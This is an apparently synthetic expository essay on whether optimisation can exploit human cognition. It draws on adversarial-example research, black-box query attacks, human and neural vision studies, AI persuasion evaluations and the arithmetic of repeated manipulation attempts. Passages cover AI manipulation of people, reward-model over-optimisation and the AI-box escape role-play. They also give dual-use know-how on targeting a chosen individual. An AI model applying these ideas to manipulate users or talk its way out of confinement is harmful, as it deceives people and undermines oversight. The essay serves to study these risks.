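# How far optimisation can exploit human cognition when people cannot be reset, inspected or simulated

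## What would it mean to exploit a human mind by optimisation?

An adversarial input is one found by search that makes a system err in a way it would not on ordinary inputs. Machine-learning researchers have produced such inputs for more than a decade, mostly for image classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to pictures. That does not settle whether anyone could do the same to a person. People already flatter, frighten and deceive one another, but nobody does it by testing thousands of approaches on the same victim, resetting the victim each time, and keeping whatever worked. An optimiser, meaning any process that searches for inputs that score high on some measure, could do that to a classifier. With a person it gets few attempts, each attempt changes the person, and any model of the person is imperfect. How much those limits restrict the search affects how developers should train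 AI systems and how people should supervise them.

### How the search works on an image classifier

A classifier takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs a score for each label. Engineers train it by computing a gradient, which measures how much a small increase in each of the network's internal numbers would change the error. They then adjust those numbers to reduce the error. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that an attacker can run the same computation with respect to the pixels. The attacker leaves the network fixed and shifts each pixel in the direction that increases the error.

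Doing this once often suffices. Doing it repeatedly works better, and the standard repeated version is projected gradient descent, which Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, write as

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(x_t, y))\big)$$

$x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ is the correct label, $L$ is the error and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The operation $\Pi$ clips the result so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than a fixed limit $\varepsilon$.

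A simple linear classifier shows how changes too small to notice can flip a picture's label. Suppose a greyscale picture has 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. A total above zero means "cat" and a total below zero means "dog". Half the weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01. The classifier correctly labels one picture of a dog, with a score of −0.6.

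Now the attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every other pixel by 0.01, which is one per cent of a pixel's range. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the total, so the 10,000 pixels together add 1.0. The picture now scores +0.4 and the label is "cat". The label changes because the attacker chose the direction of each change to match the pixel's weight. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.01, roughly a sixtieth of what is needed to change the label.

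Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Changing each of $n$ inputs by at most $\varepsilon$ can move the score by up to $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight, so the possible shift grows with the number of inputs. They tested this on a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, far larger than in the example above, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the digits.

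They also proposed that this linear behaviour explains why deep networks fail, but that explanation is in doubt. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its underlying assumption and found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The example is best taken as an illustration of how small changes add up, not as a settled explanation of the failures.

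### What the search relies on

The attacker in the example could read all 10,000 weights. This is white-box access, which means the attacker can read the target's internal workings and compute how each change of input changes its output. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the target's responses. A query consists of trying one input on the target and observing the response.

An attacker with only black-box access could still learn every weight of the linear classifier, as long as it returns its score. The attacker changes one pixel, notes the new score, restores the pixel and moves on to the next. This takes 10,001 queries, including one for the unchanged picture. But the method assumes that the classifier stays the same from the first query to the last. A reset guarantees this by returning the target to exactly the state it was in before a query, with no memory of it.

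So the search draws on four things, and a person differs on each.

1. Identical reruns. A network with fixed weights resets for free. A person who turned down a request on Monday hears the reworded version on Tuesday as a second request. The statistician Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the two assumptions that let an experimenter try one treatment and then another on the same subject: the response must not depend on when the trial happens (temporal stability), and earlier trials must not affect it (causal transience). Both are plausible for a light switch. They fail for Holland's other example, a fourth grader who has just spent a year on a new arithmetic programme and cannot go back to try the old one.

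2. White-box access. No instrument can compute how a person's decision would change with each word of a message. An optimiser can ask people why they decided as they did, and people often answer, but their account of their own reasons is one more response and may be wrong.

3. Unlimited queries. A classifier will process millions of images without complaint. A conversation yields perhaps a few dozen replies, after which the other person gets bored, grows suspicious or tells a colleague. The replies are also noisy. In the linear example a full swing of one pixel from black to white moves the score by only 0.01, and a target whose answers wobble by more than that from mood alone would hide the signal.

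4. Exact copies. Engineers can put the same network on a thousand machines and test an attack on all of them before it goes anywhere near the original. Nobody can copy a person. Other people are available in large numbers, but they are other people.

The second of these limits also applies to AI models when the companies that sell access to them keep the internals private, as they often do. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) describes two ways attackers get round this. One is to estimate the gradient from queries, roughly as in the pixel-by-pixel method. The other is to build a surrogate, a model of the target, and run the search on that instead. Attackers have white-box access to the surrogate and can reset and query it as often as they like.

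Whether that helps depends on transfer, the degree to which an input found on a surrogate also works on the real target. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) puts it as a conditional probability:

$$T = P(\text{target errs} \mid \text{surrogate errs})$$

If 100 images fool the surrogate and 30 of those also fool the target, transfer is 30%. Transfer between image models can be high. Awad and colleagues attacked large classifiers with images they had made on smaller ones, without querying the targets. The targets got only 32.88% of the images right on average when they and the surrogates had ordinary training, and 13.16% when both had adversarial training, a defence that trains a model on attacked images. Images from either kind of surrogate also transferred better to targets with the same kind of training, so similarity seems to matter. A surrogate for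 a person would have to resemble the person in whatever respects the attack exploits, and nobody can check that by inspecting the person's mind.

### Reasons, manipulation and strange inputs

"Exploiting a mind" can refer to very different things. The broadest term is persuasion, which means changing what a person believes or does through communication, whether or not it uses good reasons.

Some persuasion works by giving good reasons. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues call this rational persuasion in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). On their account, it succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. An AI system that changes a patient's mind by presenting accurate trial results does not exploit the patient.

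Manipulation means changing what a person believes or does by exploiting a weakness in their judgement rather than by giving them good reasons. Most manipulation takes familiar forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) lists guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure, gaslighting and emotional blackmail, among others. A friend of the person manipulated could usually point out the manipulation after reading the messages.

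Experts disagree about what counts as manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a common view on which manipulation works without the target's full awareness, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) likewise says that covertness is probably required. But nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, and people still call them manipulation, as the encyclopedia points out. A definition based on weakness of judgement includes them but excludes coercion, because a threat takes away a person's options and leaves their judgement intact.

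The human counterpart of the altered dog picture would be a phrase, sound or pattern that bypasses judgement altogether, and in which neither the victim nor a bystander could find a reason or a recognisable pressure. It would still count as manipulation under the definition above, but no friend could spot it. The usual examples are subliminal advertising and hypnosis, whose power the encyclopedia considers almost certainly exaggerated. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* provides some laboratory evidence of a much milder effect. It found that images made to fool vision models also influence how people classify them at a glance.

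Experiments on AI persuasion mostly cannot separate manipulation from honest persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants and called their outcome "persuasive efficacy", because a change of belief could come from honest arguments as well as manipulative ones. The frequency of manipulative tactics also did not consistently predict how often the model succeeded. A large measured effect is therefore not evidence that a model has found anything like an adversarial input.

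The kinds also differ in how much searching they take. A language model's training text contains plenty of good arguments and guilt trips, so the model starts with a known repertoire of both, though trial and error may help it choose the right guilt trip for a particular person. Nobody has written down the strange inputs, if there are any, so an optimiser would have to find them. The lack of resets and queries should therefore hinder the search for strange inputs most, and ordinary manipulation much less.

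### One person, anyone, or the average

The limits also depend on the goal. Suppose a fraudster needs one particular employee to release a payment. Every query goes to that employee and leaves a trace. Holland's "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" applies in full, since the fraudster can observe how the employee responds to one message but not how they would have responded to another in its place. The fraudster also needs one specific mistake. In the experiments by Awad and colleagues, any wrong label counted as a success, but the fraudster gains nothing if the employee gets confused and pays the wrong supplier.

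A sender is much more likely to succeed when the target can be any employee rather than a particular one. If a message works on one person in a thousand, independently from person to person, it has a 0.1% chance of working on a chosen individual but a 99.3% chance of working on at least one of 5,000 recipients. The sender doesn't need to reset anyone, because each new recipient is seeing the message for the first time.

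A third goal is to shift the average of a population, say its opinion of a policy or the hours it spends on an app. Here the limits weigh least. Holland's "statistical solution" is to give one message to some people and a different one to others, and to compare the averages:

$$T = E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$$

where $Y_t$ is the response to the message under test, $Y_c$ the response to the alternative, and $T$ (here an effect, not a transfer rate) the average difference that the message makes. If chance decides who gets which message, the comparison estimates $T$ without anyone having to receive both. It does not reveal which individuals moved. A message can raise the average while it pushes some people the other way, so success at the third goal gives only weak help with the first.

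### An optimiser need not intend anything

The definition of an optimiser does not require it to scheme, although talk of attackers and fraudsters suggests otherwise. Carroll and colleagues distinguish incentives from intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if it raises the reward the system receives in training. Intent requires something like reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective.

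A recommender system tuned for watch time may come to steer viewers into long video series, because people who have already spent hours on a series tend to carry on whether or not they enjoy it. The system can do this without any concept of a viewer's mind. Even when the software is optimised only for the next click, engineers retrain and adjust it and keep the versions that earn more, which can select for slower effects on users that nobody chose. Carroll and colleagues caution that a system may not act on an incentive, for instance because it has too little data, and they grant that the spread of clickbait and angry posts may partly reflect supply and demand.

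Chatbot training works similarly. Developers commonly score the system's outputs with a reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings. If confident prose gets good ratings even when it is wrong, training will favour confident prose. Over-optimisation means pushing such a proxy score so far that the quality it stood for stops improving or gets worse. Here the training run is the optimiser and the raters' judgement is, in effect, its target.

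The first question is whether any inputs reliably make people err. If some do, the next is how much an optimiser loses when it cannot reset or inspect its target. It may recover some of that loss, depending on how well a model of a person can stand in for the person, whether trials on many people can replace repeated trials on one, and whether training on human ratings gets round these restrictions. A far more capable system might also succeed without any earlier trials on the target. People often illustrate this possibility with the AI-box experiments, role-plays in which someone playing a confined AI tries to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it. The remaining questions are practical ones about how training and oversight can limit the search and how far those limits protect people.

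## Do people have inputs that reliably make them err?

People clearly do have such inputs in a loose sense, since optical illusions mislead most people and many still work on viewers who know the trick. But nobody found the classic illusions by using a search to maximise people's errors, and few look like an ordinary photograph with a small change. It is much less obvious that a search can start from an ordinary input and find a small change that misleads a person. The best evidence comes from vision, because researchers can run the search on image classifiers and then show the resulting images to people.

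### Altered pictures at a glance

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) used ten image classifiers as stand-ins for human vision in a search for pictures that would fool people. A picture that fools many classifiers at once is more likely to fool one that was not used in the search, and the researchers hoped that this would extend to people. They also put an artificial retina in front of the classifiers. It blurred each picture more towards the edges, as the eye does, so that the search could not rely on details no person would see.

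For a photograph of a cat, the search looked for a change that made the networks label it "dog". The change could shift each pixel by up to 32 levels on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. This is visible, but a person with time to look still sees a cat. Thirty-eight people saw such pictures for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed immediately by a rapid series of random patterns. They pressed one of two buttons to say what they had seen.

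Any smudge makes a picture harder to read, so more mistakes on the altered pictures would prove little. Some trials therefore offered only wrong answers. A participant might see an aeroplane that the search had altered towards "dog", this time by up to 40 levels, and have to call it a cat or a dog. If the change merely spoiled the picture, answers would match the search's target half the time. They matched it significantly more than half the time in all three groups of pictures. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. The paper gives the size of the bias only in a chart.

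People also made more mistakes when one of the available answers was correct. Of the 35 participants who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on altered pictures than on clean ones. As a control, the researchers turned each alteration upside down before adding it to the picture, which distorts the picture just as much but almost never makes a network err. Twenty-two of the 35 were less accurate with the original alterations than with the inverted ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which apparently draws on the same participants, reports an average rise in errors of between 4 and 9 percentage points over this control.

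The time limit matters for two reasons. People who can study a clean photograph of a cat rarely misidentify it, so a slight bias would not show up in their answers. A glance also leaves the brain little time to use its feedback connections, which carry signals from later stages of visual processing back to earlier ones. The ten networks had no such connections, so the brain resembles them more closely when it has little time. In the trials where neither button was right, the bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

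The experiment could not show why extra time helps. Feedback may make people harder to fool, or people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to different pictures, which a search on networks without feedback cannot find. If the second explanation is right, a failed attack shows only that the networks were a poor surrogate for the person, who may still be easy to fool.

### Smaller changes and no time limit

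Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller, between 2 and 16 levels. In one experiment, participants saw two copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette. The search had altered one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Both stayed on the screen until the participant chose. In some blocks of trials, participants were asked to pick the more cat-like omelette, and in others the more truck-like one.

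Even with changes of 2 levels, people's choices matched the alteration in 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network not used in the search. If the alteration determined some choices and a coin toss determined the rest, these rates would mean that the alteration determined 4% of people's choices and about 71% of the network's. Larger changes had larger effects, and across all sizes, people's choices matched the alteration about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

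Participants saw the same pair under both questions, and their choices shifted with the question. A general preference for one copy, perhaps because it is a little sharper, could easily produce an effect this small, but it cannot explain that shift.

Other researchers had already cast doubt on claims that people and networks share errors. Zhou and Firestone reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people can often anticipate how a network will label a doctored image, which is different from being fooled by it. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that even this agreement was weak. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features, such as colour, and from the short list of labels they were given. When the experimenters controlled for such factors, agreement dropped to near chance. This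 criticism also applies to the omelette experiment, but less strongly. Participants may well have guessed from some faint feature that suggested a cat, but if so, the search had put that feature there with a change of less than 1% of the brightness range.

A more serious reservation is that nobody in this experiment made a mistake, since neither omelette is a cat. When participants had to classify a single altered picture instead, they made few errors even at 16 levels. The alteration influences people's judgement when they have almost nothing else to go on, but has little effect when the picture's actual content helps them answer.

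Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both studies, nevertheless regards the result as a warning. In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), he said that targeted manipulation of people was among his largest fears about AI, and that people should worry more about stimuli built to manipulate them. The paper is more cautious, noting that a weak effect on each person can still be reliable across a population. It leaves open whether the same method could make a politician's face look more trustworthy, which would matter much more than making it look like a cat.

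### Larger effects from a better surrogate

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got far larger effects, mainly by searching on adversarially trained networks instead. These networks have learned to ignore small attacks, so a change that still fools one has to be more substantial, and often looks like something recognisable to a person too.

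They limited the total size of a change and not the shift of any one pixel. Their pictures consisted of 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each), all between 0 and 1. If $\delta_i$ is the change to number $i$, the size of the whole change is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

On this scale an all-black picture is 388 away from an all-white one, and two typical photographs are about 130 apart. People can still recognise an object through random noise of size 30 or less, so the researchers mostly limited their changes to 30 or less. A change of size 30, spread evenly, shifts each number by about 0.077, or 20 levels out of 255. This is well above the 2 levels that produced the faint bias towards cats and trucks, but below the 32 levels allowed in the experiment with brief glances.

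The researchers recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. At a budget of 30, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original animal. When the search targeted one animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, with a 55% success rate. Running the same search on ordinary networks had almost no effect on people, and neither did mixing in a real photograph of the target animal up to the same budget.

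The researchers call these routes "wormholes", because a small step in the space of pictures takes the viewer to a quite different category. The search used no human responses, so it needed neither queries nor resets. Working on a surrogate made it less effective, since people needed about twice as large a change as a similar network before they were equally disrupted. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, which suggests that the effect does not depend on a very short glance, although nobody had unlimited time to look.

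It is hard to say whether these people were wrong. If a search alters a photograph of a dog until most people see a frog, "frog" is a mistake about what the camera recorded, but it may be a fair description of the altered picture. The experiment with brief glances had an independent check, because anyone who had time saw the same picture as a cat. If a picture still looks like a frog after a minute's study, human eyesight can't serve as the check. The 2018 paper acknowledged that future attempts to fool people without a time limit would need a better standard of truth than visual labelling.

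Gaziv and colleagues do not claim that every picture has such a wormhole. They treat their figures as lower bounds because they expect a more faithful model of human vision to find more wormholes. That seems reasonable for recognising animals shown for a fifth of a second, but the figures set neither a lower nor an upper bound for judgements that take longer.

### Driving neurons

Other experimenters measure the nervous system directly instead of using a person's answers. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tested pictures on the neuron itself rather than on a surrogate. They used a network that turns any list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. A monkey looked at 40 such pictures while electrodes recorded how strongly one site in its visual cortex fired. The researchers kept the lists behind the ten pictures that produced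 the strongest firing, made 30 new lists by mixing and mutating the better ones, and started again. They ran up to 250 generations in one to three hours, or as many as 10,000 presentations.

Firing in response to the evolved pictures rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. In 25 experiments, the strongest response to an evolved picture differed significantly from the strongest response to a natural one, and the response to the evolved picture was stronger in 24 of them. Some evolved pictures resembled faces or bodies, while others didn't look like anything in particular.

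This was a black-box search on a living brain, with no resets. It succeeded even though some of the sites responded less and less to a fixed set of comparison pictures as the session went on. However, a neuron is an unusually convenient target because it responds within a fifth of a second and is soon ready for the next picture. One session can therefore supply more queries than years of conversation with a person.

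With a good surrogate, experimenters need far fewer trials on the animal. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a network model to design pictures for V4, an intermediate stage of the monkey visual system. The pictures pushed chosen sites beyond their natural firing levels and gave some independent control over whole groups of sites, though the researchers described the method as "not yet perfect".

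More recent closed-loop studies, which test the product of the search on a living brain, have refined both approaches. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* ran two searches side by side on the same neuron in macaques, each with a different picture generator, and showed each picture only once per round. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used "digital twins", models of particular macaque neurons, to search for the pictures that would excite each neuron most and least. In mice, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* started from the picture that best excited a neuron and searched for different pictures that excited it about as much. As with the linear classifier, the direction of a change mattered more than its size. Pictures made by changing the best one in random directions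 produced only 55% as much activity as the ones found by search, even though they were closer to the original.

Nobody implants electrodes in healthy volunteers for this purpose, so the human studies rely on brain scans, which measure blood flow over large groups of neurons. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (2023) used models of several people's brains to pick or generate pictures that would raise activity in chosen visual regions. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* extended the search to the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, with synthetic pictures optimised to activate models of it. A strong response in these models does not show that the pictures would frighten a person.

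In the study closest to ordinary communication, *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues scanned five people while they read 1,000 six-word sentences. They then trained a model that used a language model's internal representation of a sentence to predict how strongly the brain's language areas would respond to it. Its predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.38, and measurement noise limited the achievable correlation to 0.56. From about 1.8 million sentences, the researchers selected the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest.

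In three new people, the first set of sentences raised the response by 85.7% compared with ordinary sentences, and the second lowered it by 97.5%. The researchers scanned four others using a different arrangement of the same kinds of sentence, and found a 12.9% rise and a 56.6% fall. The effects went in the same direction in both groups, but the groups were too small and their results too different to give a good estimate of how strong the effects generally are.

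The sentence "Turin loves me not, nor will." strongly activated the language areas, while "We were sitting on the couch." hardly engaged them. Surprising wording and odd grammar mattered most, so the simplest explanation is that the language areas work harder on sentences that are harder to process. The phrase "controlling the brain" makes this effect sound more sinister than it is, since reading the Turin sentence did not change what anyone believed about Turin.

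Tuckute and colleagues also tried a search closer to the attacks on classifiers, using gradients to rewrite random sentences. The rewritten sentences raised the response by 57% in two participants, but attempts to lower it failed, probably because the sentences had come to resemble word lists, which the model had never seen in training. Selecting sentences that people had written worked better than generating new ones. This is weak evidence against the idea that the most powerful inputs must be strange, although it may only reflect the limits of this model.

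None of these experiments shows a changed decision. A biased label answers a question the experimenter chose, usually with nothing at stake. A neural response is an early step in a long process, and memory, other evidence and perhaps other people can all affect the final decision. Researchers have come closer by using a model of the chooser to steer choices, and persuasion trials measure changes in belief. But it is still largely a matter of argument whether a search could find inputs that corrupt careful reasoning or a person's values.

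### Reasoning and values

AI safety researchers debated this question in 2018, starting from an analogy with machine learning. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, and evolution and upbringing have likewise prepared people for a limited range of situations. The analogy suggests that people judge sensibly only within a small, ill-defined region of all possible inputs, and badly almost everywhere around it. This is more worrying than the idea, which most people would grant, that human judgement goes wrong in rare cases, as software with bugs does. If the analogy holds, a search for inputs that make people err could succeed by trying situations far enough from ordinary life, without having to find a rare bug.

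An AI system that sincerely tries to find out what its user would like most might generate many options and offer those the user is likely to approve of. This procedure also finds options that people overrate, which might include an entertainment more addictive than any current video game, or a moral argument that is wrong but extremely convincing. A familiar example may be a charity that does little good but is satisfying to support because it appeals to whatever part of the mind judges that one is being helpful.

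The main reply was that people, unlike image classifiers, can protect themselves by reasoning explicitly, and they often know when a situation is beyond their competence. Someone's gut feeling about an unfamiliar situation may be badly wrong, but they can notice that it is unfamiliar, slow down and think. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments far from the one in which it evolved. People evolved as foragers, but they can do physics and run insurance companies. Image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to ones they get right.

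The vision experiments provide only slight evidence on this. In the 2018 study, the bias faded when people answered slowly, which fits the idea that further processing catches the error. But Veerabadran and colleagues found a faint bias in people who could look for as long as they liked. No one in these studies had a reason to distrust the pictures, so the experiments did not really test what people do once they suspect something is wrong.

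The proponent of the analogy accepted that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But the check fails when both are wrong in the same direction. In motivated reasoning, for example, a person wants a conclusion and then finds arguments for it, so no conflict arises to confuse them. A person can also be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Cults and conspiracy theories suggest that human manipulators sometimes get past the check already, though they search for ways to do so far less persistently than an optimiser could. A person who notices the conflict may still not know what to do about it.

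This answer shows that the defence can fail, but not how often it fails or how much more searching it would take to get past it. A cult usually needs months, considerable isolation and a recruit who was already looking for something, and most people it approaches walk away. The defence may therefore be strong but beatable, or it may only look strong because nobody has yet tested it very hard.

There is also a philosophical difficulty, similar to the one about the dog and the frog. A classifier errs when its label differs from the right one, but if a person's values are the standard, it is unclear what it would mean for those values to be wrong. A person who comes to love a new entertainment above everything else may simply have new values. One response is that people's values apply to their mental picture of a situation, and that in a sufficiently alien situation they can't form a usable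 picture, so their preferences are close to arbitrary. Another is that people can examine their own values and regard some as better founded than others, as addicts do when they wish they were not addicted. A change in values could then count as an error, at least if the person would condemn it on reflection. This test helps less when the change has also altered what they would say on reflection.

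A different kind of sceptic accepted nearly all of this but asked what the comparison with machine learning added. Everyone in the discussion agreed that some inputs make people behave badly by standards they would endorse, and that thinking well is harder than manipulating someone. But the details of the problem and the remedies look very different from those in machine-learning security. Nobody can put a person's moral judgement through adversarial training. People can also sleep on a decision, ask a friend or refuse to answer, and an ordinary image classifier can't do any of these.

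This doubt seems right about remedies, but the comparison is more useful as a warning about everyday evidence. A classifier that gets nearly every ordinary photograph right can still fail on nearly every photograph altered to fool it, so a good record on ordinary inputs is weak evidence about what a deliberate search for errors would find. The evidence about people's reliability comes mostly from ordinary inputs, plus other people's attempts to mislead them.

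### What a lasting failure would look like

Another argument from the same circle is that flashing lights and strings of nonsense are unlikely to cause a lasting failure. It comes from a thought experiment in which a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to copies of themselves, who pass parts on in turn. A bad idea does lasting damage in such a chain only if it survives being passed on, and people seldom repeat anything exactly.

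Suppose a pattern of lights made viewers pass it on. If one of them reproduced it slightly wrongly, it would probably stop working, because its effect depended on exact details and nothing in human nature would restore them. A grievance survives bad retelling much better, because ordinary human tendencies lead later listeners to put back what was lost, such as the villain or the outrage. A failure that can sustain itself should therefore look like normal behaviour taken to an extreme, such as excessive loyalty, suspicion or enthusiasm.

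People can also fall into self-reinforcing patterns of thought without an adversary, whereas an adversarial input is a problem mainly when something is searching for it. But changing conditions such as who talks to whom or how long people have to think may break up these patterns, while researchers have found adversarial inputs to classifiers very hard to eliminate.

The argument applies only to failures that must sustain themselves. A sender who can deliver an identical message to each person directly does not need people to retell it, and a fraudster needs the employee to be wrong only once. A fragile and peculiar input would work in either case, if anyone could find it.

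## What does an optimiser lose when its target cannot be reset or inspected?

An optimiser that can inspect its target can see how to improve an input, so it needs fewer attempts. A reset undoes whatever an attempt did to the target, such as making it suspicious. Researchers have measured the value of inspection by attacking image classifiers with and without access to their internals. Nobody can reset a person for comparison, so claims about the value of resets come from calculation, theory and studies of how repeated contact affects people.

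### How many queries replace a look inside

With white-box access, an attacker gets the whole gradient from one backward pass, a computation that works back through the network from its output to its input. An attacker who can only query the network can still measure the gradient one number at a time, as in the linear example. The general form of this method, called finite differences, is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{F(x + h e_i) - F(x)}{h}$$

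$F$ is the score, $x$ is the input, $h$ is a small step, and $e_i$ indicates that only number $i$ changes. Estimating the gradient for an input of $d$ numbers takes $d+1$ queries. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so one gradient takes 150,529 queries, and an attack of 100 steps would take about 15 million.

Attackers rarely pay that much. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, shifted all the numbers in a picture at once, in many random directions, and averaged the directions, giving more weight to those that produced higher scores:

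$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{hn}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\,F(x + h u_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is a random direction and $n$ was 50. The pictures measured 299 by 299 pixels, so the true gradient had 268,203 components, and 50 queries estimate it very poorly. But the estimate points uphill on average, which is enough for the attack to make progress. The median attack took 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps, to make the network output a particular wrong label.

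The cost depended heavily on how much the network revealed in its answers.

| What the attacker saw | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| The scores of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

An attacker who sees only a label has no score to follow. Ilyas and colleagues made a substitute score by adding slight random noise to each picture 50 times and counting how often the classifier gave the label they wanted. Each measurement therefore took 50 queries instead of one, which accounts for most of the increase to 2.7 million queries.

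Later attacks need far fewer queries. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack that changes square patches of a picture at random positions. It needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier attack of the same kind. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, ran the Square Attack on the type of network that Ilyas and colleagues had used, with the same limit on the change. It took 221 queries on average, with a median of 31. The 370-fold drop since 2018 overstates the improvement, because any wrong label counted as a success in the newer test, while the 2018 attacks had to produce a particular one.

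Attacks are still harder when the attacker wants a particular label and can see only labels. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) succeeded on 24.6% of pictures within 1,000 queries and on 40.2% within 5,000. It could change each pixel by four times as much as in 2018, so the comparison favours it.

Part of the reduction in queries comes from what the attacker already knows. GuidedRay starts from a real picture that has the wanted label and tries variations on the direction leading towards it. In a preliminary test, directions taken from such pictures reached the wanted label about 10% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions taken from unrelated pictures. With 30 example pictures instead of one, the success rate within 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% to 77.4%. A surrogate can also provide a good starting point, which in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) cut the average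 number of queries for a label-only attack from 10,522 to 2,350.

An attacker who cannot look inside a network sometimes succeeds as often as one who can. Krone and colleagues also attacked a network with strong adversarial training. Their black-box method fooled it on 18% of 100 pictures, and so did projected gradient descent with full white-box access and the same number of steps. The network's training limited both attacks far more than the level of access did. Yuan and colleagues likewise succeeded on only 5.7% of pictures within 5,000 queries when they attacked defended networks. A target may therefore be easy or hard to fool whether or not people can inspect it.

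### Why a person is more expensive to query

All these attacks rely on a network that returns the same answer whenever it receives the same picture, but people's answers are noisy. Suppose an optimiser wants to know which of two versions of a message works better. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ answers has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the difference between two such averages has a typical error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To pick the better version about 98% of the time, the optimiser needs the true difference $\Delta$ to be twice that error, which gives

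$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

answers for each version.

In the linear example, one pixel moves the score by at most 0.01. If the score also varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the optimiser would need 800 answers for each version, and measuring every weight would take about 8 million queries instead of 10,001. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of answers needed.

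Yes-or-no answers carry little information, so an optimiser needs many of them. If a new wording raises the chance that someone agrees from 50% to 52%, the optimiser needs about 5,000 answers per wording to detect the improvement. One person cannot give 5,000 independent answers to the same request.

This overstates the problem in one respect, because a search need not settle every comparison before moving on. The gradient estimates of Ilyas and colleagues were also mostly noise, yet their attack still moved towards its goal over a couple of hundred steps. Noise in people's answers slows the search and increases the number of answers it needs, but does not make it impossible in principle.

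The number of things to vary also matters. A fraudster might have perhaps ten choices to make, such as the pretext, the sender and the time of day, with two options for each. If the effects add up and the answers are free of noise, eleven queries are enough to find the best combination. The differences may also be large, since a request from the finance director probably works much better than one from a stranger. A person's reply also often contains more than a label or a score. For example, an employee who writes "I can't do this without a purchase order" reveals that the fraudster needs to forge one.

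Being unable to inspect people is therefore only a modest obstacle to familiar manipulation. It is a much bigger obstacle to searching for strange inputs like the altered dog picture, because noise would hide the effect of each tiny change.

### When a failed attempt cannot be undone

Suppose an optimiser keeps making attempts on one person. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01. With probability 0.05 the person detects it and ends all contact, and otherwise nothing changes. The optimiser can succeed on a later attempt only if all earlier ones passed without result, so its chance of ever succeeding is

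$$0.01 + 0.94(0.01) + 0.94^2(0.01) + \dots = \frac{0.01}{0.06} \approx 17\%$$

The optimiser has an almost 16% chance of succeeding within the first 50 attempts. Unlimited further attempts would add less than one percentage point, because by then the person has very probably cut contact.

With resets, the optimiser can undo every failed attempt, including the ones the person detected. It fails overall only if every single attempt fails, so its chance of success after 300 attempts is

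$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

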